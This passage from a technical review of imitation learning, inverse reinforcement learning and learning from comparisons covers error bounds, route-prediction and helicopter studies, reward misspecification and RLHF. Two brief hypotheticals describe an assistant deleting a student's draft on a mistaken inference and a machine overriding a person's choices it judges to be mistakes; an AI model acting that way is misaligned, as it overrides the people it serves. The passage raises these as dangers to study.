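The quadratic bound is often too pessimistic. Foster and colleagues study cloning with the log loss, which maximises the probability of the expert's actions, and assume the learner uses the same policy at every step. If the expert is deterministic and the learner's policy class includes the expert's policy, the reward lost by cloning grows at most in proportion to H. If the total reward for a run also has a fixed limit, the bound doesn't depend on H.

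This is because each demonstration tests a policy over a whole run. A policy that departs from the expert at some point in a tenth of runs has only a 0.5 per cent chance of matching 50 complete demonstrations, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. Foster and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the expert can improve on this. In their experiments with a simulated walker and an Atari game, the share of the possible reward that the clone missed did not grow with the length of the task.

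Quadratic growth can return if the learner needs a separate policy for each step, or if the expert chooses at random. When the learner needs separate policies, asking the expert more questions doesn't help in the worst case either, according to *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020).

Copying the expert is harder for robots because their actions are continuous quantities, such as forces. A network can come close to the expert's action but rarely matches it exactly, so the whole-run argument fails. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die away by themselves.

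Their proof uses two systems that a learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own system but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. In a simulation of such a system, the learned policies' errors grew until the policies did worse than applying no control.

The result covers every method, including offline IRL, that learns only from the expert's data and returns a smooth, deterministic policy. Inferring a reward therefore doesn't prevent compounding error unless the learner can also find out what its actions do. Simchowitz and colleagues found that cloning does better with a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, and better still if the robot commits to several actions at a time. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states can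 also keep the error small.

### What practice costs

An IRL method that learns by practising in the environment has to solve a series of reinforcement-learning problems, each of which can be much harder than the original imitation problem. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an expert who always turns left in a branching maze. During training, the reward network may wrongly give a high reward to another endpoint, which the learner has to search for. With two choices at each of 30 junctions, there are about a billion endpoints. Swamy and colleagues prove that in the worst case, the number of trial steps standard IRL needs grows exponentially with the task length.

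Most of that search is unnecessary, because the demonstrations already show where a good policy spends its time. Swamy and colleagues therefore start many of the learner's practice runs from states in the demonstrations. The number of trial steps needed per round then grows only polynomially with the task length. But the learner no longer practises from the states its own mistakes lead to, so its error can again grow with the square of the task length. Their practical algorithm, FILTER, starts some runs from demonstration states and others from the task's usual starting states.

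The experiments tested FILTER on simulated robots, with 25 demonstrations for each task. Simple cloning already matched the expert on the standard locomotion tasks, so the experiments made these harder by sometimes replacing the learner's action with a random one. FILTER then beat both standard IRL and cloning in four of the five environments, which included two unmodified mazes. FILTER needs a simulator that can start from any state, which a real robot can't do.

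*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) extends this work to learners that can't fully reproduce the expert's behaviour. Such a learner may have no policy that visits the same states as the expert, so practising only from the expert's states can waste time. Results improve when the learner also starts from states that its best possible policy would visit. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds the expert's transitions to the learner's stored experience instead of using resets. It also uses the expert's next action when estimating the value of a state.

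In *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an IRL method needed 0.7 to 1.5 million trial steps (140 to 299 rounds of 5,000) to reach 90 per cent of the expert's performance on four simulated robots, even with expert transitions in its stored experience. Cloning the expert requires no trial steps.

### Taxi routes

Practice is much easier when the learner has a map and can plan on it. Ziebart's group used this in 2008 to test maximum-entropy IRL on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS recorded more than 100,000 miles of driving over 12 weeks, on a road network with over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions. They described each route with 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and learned a weight for each feature. They trained on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their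 start and end points.

| Model | Average share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Bayesian IRL's model of choice | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The learned weights are also easy to interpret, because Ziebart and colleagues could convert them into seconds of driving. Each extra road segment, for example, counted as 1.4 seconds, which penalised routes made up of many short roads.

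They did not compare the method with cloning, but the task suits a reward much better than a policy. The drivers' preferences stay the same whatever the destination, while the correct turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. A reward table for Pittsburgh needs one number for each of the 900,000 transitions, whereas a policy table needs that many for each of the 300,000 possible destinations, or 270 billion in all.

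### Helicopter aerobatics

In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues used a pilot's demonstrations to help find both a model of a radio-controlled helicopter and a reward for flying it. The helicopter then performed a flip, a roll and two kinds of funnel.

Their best-known results use a different method. Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, infer the path that the pilot meant to fly. They collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre and kept roughly the best five. Their algorithm treats each demonstration as a noisy copy of the same intended path, flown at a slightly different pace. It aligns the demonstrations in time and estimates a path that fits them all and that the helicopter could fly. Simply averaging them might produce a path that is physically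 impossible.

The researchers then chose by hand a reward that penalises departures from this path, and a fairly wide range of such rewards worked. The researchers distinguish their method from IRL, which extracts a reward instead of a path. The helicopter results are therefore evidence for inferring an expert's intention, but not for any particular way of recovering a reward.

The pilot agreed that the controller flew better than he had in his demonstrations. In the first of two airshows, its position error was 3.29 metres on the first flight and fell to 1.75 metres after the researchers added data from its own flights to the model. The researchers had repeatedly failed to write a workable path by hand for the "tic-toc", a manoeuvre in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum, but the inferred path worked on the first attempt. A related controller, whose target came from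 the pilot's best demonstration, landed the helicopter safely with its engine off in all 25 attempts.

### New walls and new transitions

Neither project tested whether a reward still works after the environment changes, but Fu and colleagues did so for AIRL. In addition to the experiment on the ant with disabled legs, they trained an agent to reach a goal in a small maze and then moved the opening from one side to the other. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal. GAIL's learned policy and the rewards that could depend on the action led the agent back to the old route, which was now blocked.

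They also used random problems with 16 states and 4 actions, where they could check the learned reward against the true one. The state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and that reward still led to optimal behaviour after they changed the transitions. After the change, the unrestricted version did only slightly better than random actions. The true reward in this test depended only on the state, as the method assumes.

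When the environment stayed the same, inferring a reward brought no clear benefit over copying the expert. On four standard control tasks, unrestricted AIRL scored higher than GAIL on two and lower on the other two, mostly by small margins. Villin's group found that inferring a reward in a single environment doesn't guarantee an advantage when the environment changes, either.

### Google Maps

The largest published application is again in route choice. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) used 110 million training routes on a road network with 200 million states. Its largest reward model has 360 million parameters and took 1.4 years of GPU time to train, spread over many GPUs.

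This was possible partly because the road network is known and deterministic, so the learner never has to explore. Barnes and colleagues also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each. They simplified the graph, partly by merging segments where a driver has only one way to continue, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no loss of accuracy.

The last change was to the planning step. Maximum-entropy IRL considers every possible route to the destination, which is slow. Finding only the best route is fast but works poorly when drivers don't take it. Barnes and colleagues combined the two in an algorithm called RHIP, which uses the soft Bellman equation for a limited number of steps and then assumes the driver follows the best route for the rest of the trip. With ten soft steps, it trained 70 per cent faster than the maximum-entropy method and was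 slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest.

The table gives the share of test trips in nine metropolitan areas for which the predicted route matched the real one exactly.

| Method and reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
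| RHIP, weighted sum of features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| RHIP, neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP, one number per road segment | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| RHIP, network plus one number per segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, same combined reward | 50.1% | 54.9% |

Worldwide, the final model raised the figure for driving from 42.8 per cent with hand-tuned penalties to 49.6 per cent, a relative gain of about 16 per cent. The gain of about 24 per cent for two-wheelers was measured only in the nine areas. RHIP's lead over the next-best IRL method is less than half a per cent, so the choice of reward model mattered far more than the choice of algorithm.

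Learning a separate reward for each road segment helped most, but such a reward may correct an error in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error and improved the directions.

Barnes and colleagues did not test a cloned policy, but they argue that one would be impractical because the system would have to run the policy at every step of every requested route. With a reward function, the system can calculate each segment's reward once, store the results and use a fast search to answer each request.

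### Cloning with more data

Cloning is still the standard method in robotics. *Large Model Empowered Embodied AI* (2025), a survey, calls it the most important approach to imitation and describes how diffusion models and transformers have reduced its weaknesses. Developers now train cloned policies on large sets of demonstrations covering many tasks. If more data and better networks were enough, there would be little reason to train robots by trial and error on an inferred reward.

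Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, tested this on 12 simulated tasks in which a robot arm works from camera images. Their system, SAILOR, starts with a cloned diffusion policy and adds a learned world model, which predicts the results of actions, and a learned reward model, which scores how much those results resemble the expert's. Before each move, SAILOR uses the world model to try out adjustments to the cloned plan, and the robot takes only the first step of the best adjusted plan.

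SAILOR succeeded more often than the diffusion policy on all 12 tasks when both had the same demonstrations. When Jain and colleagues gave the diffusion policy more demonstrations, its success rate levelled off after about 100, and it did not catch up even with 200, roughly ten times as many as SAILOR had. However, SAILOR also had a limited number of trial runs in the simulator, and the diffusion policy had none. The world model helped SAILOR learn efficiently from those runs, and an IRL method without a world model did worse than SAILOR even with five times as many trial steps.

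These results measure success at the task. SAILOR's reward model, like GAIL's discriminator, only separates the expert from the current learner and isn't meant to recover the expert's goals. Swamy and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers mostly use IRL to imitate or predict behaviour. The route studies also score predictions. Two rewards that differ only by potential shaping would get the same score on the original road network, and nobody has the drivers' true rewards to check them against.

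## What happens when the expert is not as rational as the model says?

A student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A learner that treats people as noisily optimal may conclude that the student didn't care much about the deadline. A better explanation is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, use this example to show that assuming the wrong bias is dangerous too. If the learner thinks the student overvalues short-term rewards, it may infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

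Most IRL methods use one of three behavioural models: perfect optimality, the soft-optimal policy of maximum causal entropy, or the Boltzmann model of Bayesian IRL, with its confidence parameter α. The last two allow for only random mistakes, but many human mistakes are systematic.

### Mistake or taste

Suppose an expert in the two rooms always presses right, and so keeps moving between A and B. Perhaps it wants the reward for pressing left in B but has mixed up the levers there. Or perhaps it likes pressing right, which gives it a reward of 1 each time, and cares about nothing else. Both explanations predict every press, but a helper who takes over the levers in B needs to know which is correct. The helper should press left forever if the expert is making a mistake, and right forever if the expert likes pressing right. Under either explanation, the right plan is worth 2 and the other is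 worth nothing.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without assumptions about how a person plans, even complete knowledge of their behaviour rules out no reward function. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The pair fits the person's behaviour if p(R) equals the observed policy. Whatever the observed policy is, every reward function fits it with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward and always return that policy.

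Caution helps only a little. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that, for any policy the learner follows, there is some reward under which it loses at least half the maximum loss possible across all policies and rewards. In the example, the helper could toss a coin at the start to choose between the two plans. It would then lose 1 on average under either explanation, half the maximum loss of 2, and no other plan has a smaller worst-case loss.

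When many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation. They show that these absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit:

- The expert wants nothing, and its planner always returns the observed policy.
- The expert gets 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the largest immediate reward.
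- The expert gets −1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the smallest immediate reward.

Any explanation that fits already contains a program for the expert's policy, since running the planner on the reward produces that policy. Each absurd explanation needs only that program and a few extra steps. If the programming language can express those steps briefly, an absurd explanation can't be much longer than the shortest explanation that fits. A realistic explanation of the lever expert also has to describe how the expert mixed up the levers.

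Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour doesn't even distinguish a reward from its opposite. An expert who maximises a reward behaves exactly like one who minimises its negative, and the second description is longer by only a couple of minus signs. The two experts behave alike in every environment, so watching the expert under other conditions, which can remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, doesn't help here.

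Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the realistic explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. They point out that a realistic account of a person must specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational. Even if this argument fails, the sign problem remains.

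The learner therefore needs beliefs about what people tend to want or how they tend to reason, which it can't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. People must share some of them, since they often agree about when someone else is making a mistake.

Examining how the expert makes decisions might also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet either to win money or to flatter her opponent by losing to him. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she presumably wants the money. If it estimates that chance from her opponent's confidence and calls when it is below one half, she presumably wants to lose. Both procedures can produce the same call. But an observer has to know what each variable stands for, which is much harder to determine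 for a brain than for a labelled program.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out which errors in the learner's behavioural model still leave the inferred reward usable. Let f be the learner's model of how the expert turns a reward into a policy, and let g be the true process. If the true reward is R\*, the learner observes the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward R with f(R) = g(R\*). For f to be robust to g, every such R must be equivalent to R\*. The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f can produce every policy g can, and that f never gives the same policy for two rewards that aren't equivalent.

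Skalse and Abate use two standards for treating two rewards as equivalent. The weaker standard requires them to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if an agent has to choose between suboptimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
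| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann | Any, if the expert sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong α |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on the entropy bonus |

The Boltzmann model tolerates the most error. The learner still finds the correct optimal policy whether the expert presses the better lever in each room 51 or 99 per cent of the time. But a soft-optimal expert can fail to favour the better action at all, because it may prefer a slightly worse road that leaves more good routes open. A wrong α or entropy weight is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred reward.

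None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker standard. This is a concern because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. But both standards require exact equivalence, and Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to lead to nearly correct policies.

### A discount factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5

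In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards. To calculate it, they reduce each reward to its smallest equivalent version, scale that to length one, and halve the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the true one, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

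The reason is potential shaping, which cancels out only under the discount factor used to calculate it. Suppose the soft-optimal lever expert has a discount factor of 0.5 and the learner assumes 0.51. One reward that then fits the expert's behaviour is, in round numbers:

| Room and lever | True reward | A reward that fits with 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| A, left | 0 | 0 |
| A, right | 0 | −102 |
| B, left | 1 | 99 |
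| B, right | 0 | 200 |

With a discount factor of 0.51, the penalty of 102 for leaving A exactly cancels the extra 200 available in B one step later. With 0.5, that 200 is worth only 100, so going to B seems to be a net loss. An agent that maximises this reward with the correct discount factor goes to A and stays there, earning a true reward of 0. A smaller error in the discount factor can do the same damage if the potential is larger. Planning with 0.51 as well would solve the problem for this reward, but the theorem also covers that case, because this fix fails for other true rewards.

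A wrong transition model can cause a similar failure when the reward depends on where a move ends. In Skalse and Abate's example, an expert walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any move that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for moving diagonally right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery grid, both average 1 for a step right, −1 for a step left and 0 for a step up or down, so they produce the same behaviour. On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the two rewards are opposites. A learner that wrongly assumes the grid is dry will infer the same reward in both cases, so it must be badly wrong in at least one.

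Small errors in the observed policy can also lead to a very different inferred reward. If pressing left in B gives a reward of 0.01 and everything else gives 0, the soft-optimal expert presses left there 50.3 per cent of the time. If the reward is −0.01 instead, it does so 49.7 per cent of the time. The two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders but lead to almost the same behaviour. Ignoring tiny rewards doesn't solve the problem, since adding a large shaping term makes the rewards large without changing the behaviour.

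These are worst-case results, so a single troublesome pair of rewards rules out a guarantee, however unlikely that pair is. Skalse and Abate note that limiting the candidate rewards may remove such pairs, provided the true reward is still a candidate. In the two rooms, knowing that pressing right gives 0 is enough. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.51 then infers rewards of 0.995 for left in B and 0.005 for left in A. Even with 0.9 it infers 0.85 and 0.15, which still lead to the correct plan.

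### How bad is it in experiments?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they also prove a negative theorem. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is an expert who is arbitrarily close to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. Such an expert would need an odd preference for exactly the recorded actions over almost identical ones, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

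Their positive theorem applies when the log-probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters θ. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. In that case

E‖θ̂ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) E[KL(expert, model)],

where θ̂ is the learner's estimate, θ\* is the true value and c measures the strength of the concavity. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the expert's action probabilities differ from the model's, averaged over the states the expert visits. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. That limit may still be high: for an expert with mistaken beliefs about the transitions, the bound on the divergence includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when γ is 0.99.

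Hong and colleagues tested this on small grids where the learner had to infer the reward for reaching a goal. The simulated experts underestimated their chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In both cases, small differences between the model and the behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner designed to assume near-optimal play inferred the wrong location for the pad. The error fell steadily as the researchers moved the learner's model of the players towards a clone of the players' behaviour.

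Skalse and Abate object that the positive theorem assumes only one reward fits the data, which is rarely true. The theorem also measures error by numerical distance, so rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 count as almost the same even though they lead to opposite behaviour. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations. Their experiments also required the learner to infer only a single number, so the large shaping terms behind Skalse and Abate's examples could not arise. The results are therefore encouraging mainly for designers who already know most of the reward.

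### Irrational experts can reveal more

A bias can be useful if the learner understands it. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated biased experts by changing parts of the Bellman equation. For example, a smaller discount factor makes an expert short-sighted, while distorted transition probabilities make it too optimistic or give it an illusion of control. The researchers gave the learner the correct model of each bias and tested it on 20 random problems with 10 states each. Given enough data, every type of bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses helped the learner, at some strength, more than perfect rationality did.

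An irrational expert can reveal more about its reward than a rational one, because a rational expert may behave in the same way under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead always merged between two cars, however much the driver valued speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if speed mattered enough. The learner needed 1.39 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) to identify the right reward out of four. The short-sighted driver's behaviour supplied 0.70 nats, and the far-sighted driver's only 0.004. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task.

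The benefit disappears if the learner doesn't model the bias. A learner that treated biased experts as Boltzmann-rational could end up with a worse estimate of the reward than it had before seeing any behaviour. In one grid, a short-sighted expert takes a small reward nearby because it doesn't plan far enough ahead to account for a larger one further away. The Boltzmann learner infers that the two rewards are nearly equal.

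However, the learner doesn't need an exact model of the expert's bias. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that used the Boltzmann model. All these experts were simulated, because nobody can look up a real person's reward to check the answer.

### Learning the bias from data

If nobody knows which bias an expert has, the learner could try to infer it. Shah and colleagues make this possible by assuming that the expert plans the same way in similar tasks. They represent the expert's planning as a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy.

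In one version of the method, the learner knows the demonstrator's reward in some tasks. It first trains the network to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour in those tasks, then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in the other tasks. The other version has no known rewards and assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It starts with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

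Shah and colleagues tested both on random 14-by-14 grids, using 8,000 demonstrations from each of 12 simulated demonstrators. The version with known rewards was given them for 7,000 of these demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred reward. "Noisy" demonstrators choose actions with Boltzmann probabilities, and hyperbolic discounters give too much weight to rewards that come soon.

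| Demonstrator | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn, some rewards known | Learn, start from optimal | Exact planner, no bias learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% | 98% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 71% | 82% | 87% | 98% |
| Optimal, noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% | 9% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounter, noisy | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% | 48% |
| Average of all 12 | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% | 72% |

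The first four methods use the same kind of network, and among them learning the bias works best on average. But the network only approximates planning. For demonstrators without noise, an exact planner that ignored the bias usually did better than either learning method, so Shah and colleagues conclude that approximate planning hurts performance more than learning the bias helps. That conclusion doesn't hold for noisy demonstrators, for whom the exact planner often failed badly.

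Starting from an optimal planner was essential when no rewards were known. Without that start, the second method earned less than 3 per cent of the maximum, as one would expect if the learner has no information about whether the demonstrator is seeking or avoiding rewards.

Outside a simulation, it is hard to know a person's rewards. A poker player, for example, may not be trying to win money. The learner also needs the person to have the same bias in new tasks as in those where the rewards are known, but Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

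### Keeping several explanations open

A Bayesian learner can infer an expert's rewards and biases together by assigning probabilities to combinations of them. Owain Evans and colleagues did this for short-sighted planners and hyperbolic discounters. The method works only if the biases it considers include one close to the expert's.

The Bayesian learner described earlier considered rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for pressing left in B. If the true reward is 1 but the expert confuses the levers there and presses left only 4 times out of 20, a learner that doesn't consider confusion becomes 97 per cent sure that the reward is −1. A learner that initially gives confusion a 50 per cent chance ends up with a probability of 55 per cent for a reward of 1 and 43 per cent for −1. Because these probabilities are so close, it should find out more before taking over the levers.

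The learner can also choose the plan with the smallest worst-case loss, as Lazzati and Metelli proposed in 2025 for cases where several rewards fit the behaviour equally well. But they consider only rewards that fit under the assumed behavioural model, so a wrong model may exclude the true reward. Allowing for more biases makes this less likely but increases the worst-case loss. If every planner is possible, Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies, and no plan can guarantee a loss below half the maximum.

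Confidently judging a person to be irrational also carries a danger. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine that only maximises a person's inferred reward has a reason to override any choice it classifies as a mistake.

### When the human is teaching

IRL usually assumes that the expert pursues a reward without trying to teach the observer. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) instead describe a game in which a human and a robot both want to maximise the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The human may therefore give up some reward now to show the robot what the reward is. In the two rooms, an expert who starts in B and wants to teach the robot would visit A and come back, whereas one who only wants to collect rewards would never leave B, and the robot would never see what to do in A.

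The robot must then interpret the human's actions as lessons, which relies on another behavioural model that can be wrong. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that when the robot doesn't know whether a person is teaching, interpreting them literally, as someone simply doing the task, is more robust than assuming they are teaching.

Such games are also hard to solve, because the robot has to plan while it is still uncertain about the goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2025) trains an assistant to do this in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a study with human players, the assistant reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building. This shows that a robot can help when it is very uncertain about the goal, but a building plan is much narrower than a person's preferences in general.

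People also reveal what they want when they write a reward function for a machine. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat the written reward as evidence about the true one, and assume that the designer chose it because it works well in the environments the designer had in mind. If w is the true list of feature weights and w̃ the written one, then

P(w̃|w) ∝ exp(β w·μ(w̃)),

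where μ(w̃) is the feature expectations of the behaviour that w̃ produces in those environments, and β measures how reliably the designer chooses well.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for rooms A and B, and the robot later finds a door to room C. The written reward for C is 0 only because the designer never thought about it. Since C was not in the designer's tests, any true reward for C is equally consistent with the written one. A robot that plans for the worst case therefore stays out, which protects it if C is dangerous but also keeps it out if C is harmless or useful. The method needs to know which environments the designer considered, and the robot must be able to recognise that C is new. If its sensors can't distinguish C from B, it will apply B's reward there with no sign that anything is wrong.

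## How does learning from comparisons differ from learning from demonstrations?

Learning from comparisons requires a model of how people judge behaviour, whereas IRL requires a model of how they produce it. People can often judge behaviour they can't produce. For example, most people can't fly a helicopter upside down, but they can tell a smooth roll from a crash.

### From labels to a reward

Researchers had been learning from people's rankings for several years before Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the idea work with deep neural networks. Their method is the standard example of forward reward modelling, which trains an explicit reward model on comparisons and then optimises a policy against it. With human judges, the usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It has four steps:

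1. The current policy acts in the environment.
2. The learner picks pairs of segments from this behaviour and shows them to a judge as clips of one or two seconds. The judge prefers one, calls them equal, or can't compare them, in which case the learner discards the pair.
3. The learner adjusts the reward model to predict the judge's labels.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy for the predicted reward, and the new behaviour supplies new pairs.

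Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If R(σ) is the total predicted reward along a segment σ, then

P(σ₁ preferred to σ₂) = exp R(σ₁) / (exp R(σ₁) + exp R(σ₂))

Only the difference between the totals matters. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Chess players' Elo ratings predict results in the same way. The learner then minimises the cross-entropy loss

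−Σ [μ log P + (1 − μ) log(1 − P)]

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs, and μ is 1 if the judge prefers σ₁, 0 if the judge prefers σ₂ and ½ for a tie. The loss is large when the model gives a low probability to what the judge actually said.

In the two rooms, let segment one be two left presses in B, and segment two a right press in A followed by a left press in B. The reward model starts at zero everywhere, so it predicts a probability of 0.5 that the judge prefers segment one. Suppose the judge does prefer it, which gives a loss of 0.69. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises segment one's total reward relative to segment two's by changing the rewards for the presses in which they differ. The reward for left in B rises to 0.5 and the reward for right in A falls to −0.5. The model now predicts 0.73, and the loss is 0.31.

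This update needs no transition probabilities and no planning. Maximum-entropy IRL has to plan again after every update, because what an expert does now depends on what might happen later. In forward reward modelling, planning happens only in step 4.

Christiano and colleagues modified the basic method by training three reward networks and averaging their predictions. They asked judges to compare the pairs of clips on which the networks disagreed most, although in some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. They also assumed that judges answer at random 10 per cent of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. Clips worked much better than single frames for the same number of labels. On the robotics tasks, training the model to predict comparisons also worked much better than training it to predict each clip's true total reward,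 probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning from the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human labels each. The policy never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. Judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars, which the score does not reward.

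The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Nobody had to demonstrate a backflip or write a reward for one. IRL can also improve on its expert if the expert's mistakes are random. A learner that infers the lever expert's reward and optimises it fully will press right in A every time, while the expert does so only 59 per cent of the time. But IRL still needs an expert who does the task well enough for its behaviour to show what it wants, whereas someone comparing attempts only has to recognise success.

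### Choosing from two options or from all of them

Demonstrations and comparisons can both be seen as noisily rational choices. Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan set out this view in 2020 under the name reward-rational choice. As Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, explain it, a person picks one option from a set, and in a world without chance the probability of each option is

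P(option) = exp(β R(option)) / Σ exp(β R(other options and this one))

where R is the total reward of the behaviour that the option stands for and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. A comparison is a choice between two segments. A demonstration is a choice from every possible trajectory. Switching a robot off fits the formula too, as a choice between letting it continue and making it stay where it is.

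In the earlier example, an expert starts in B and presses two levers, and the four possible paths have total rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 0. With β = 1, an expert choosing from all four paths presses left twice with probability e²/(e² + e + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.61. A judge who sees only the best two paths prefers pressing left twice with probability e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. Both numerators are e², but the first denominator is the normaliser Z that guided cost learning had to estimate from samples, while the second always has two terms.

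Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write both likelihoods as discrete-choice problems of the kind economists study. They point out that the demonstration version assumes the learner knows every action available to the expert. Learning from comparisons doesn't require this assumption, because each comparison specifies its own options.

Because of this resemblance, writers disagree about what "inverse reinforcement learning" (IRL) covers. Some use the term for any method that infers a reward from human data, while others keep it for methods that learn from demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* surveys preference-based training as a form of IRL, but its table of problem settings lists IRL and preference-based reinforcement learning separately. The table puts T-REX in the preference category,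 although its paper's title describes it as inverse reinforcement learning. The narrower usage is clearer for asking what the data can reveal, because demonstrations and comparisons differ a good deal in that respect.

### What comparisons can reveal

An expert can only choose among paths that start in its current state, so its behaviour can't reveal potential shaping. A judge, however, can compare segments that start in different states.

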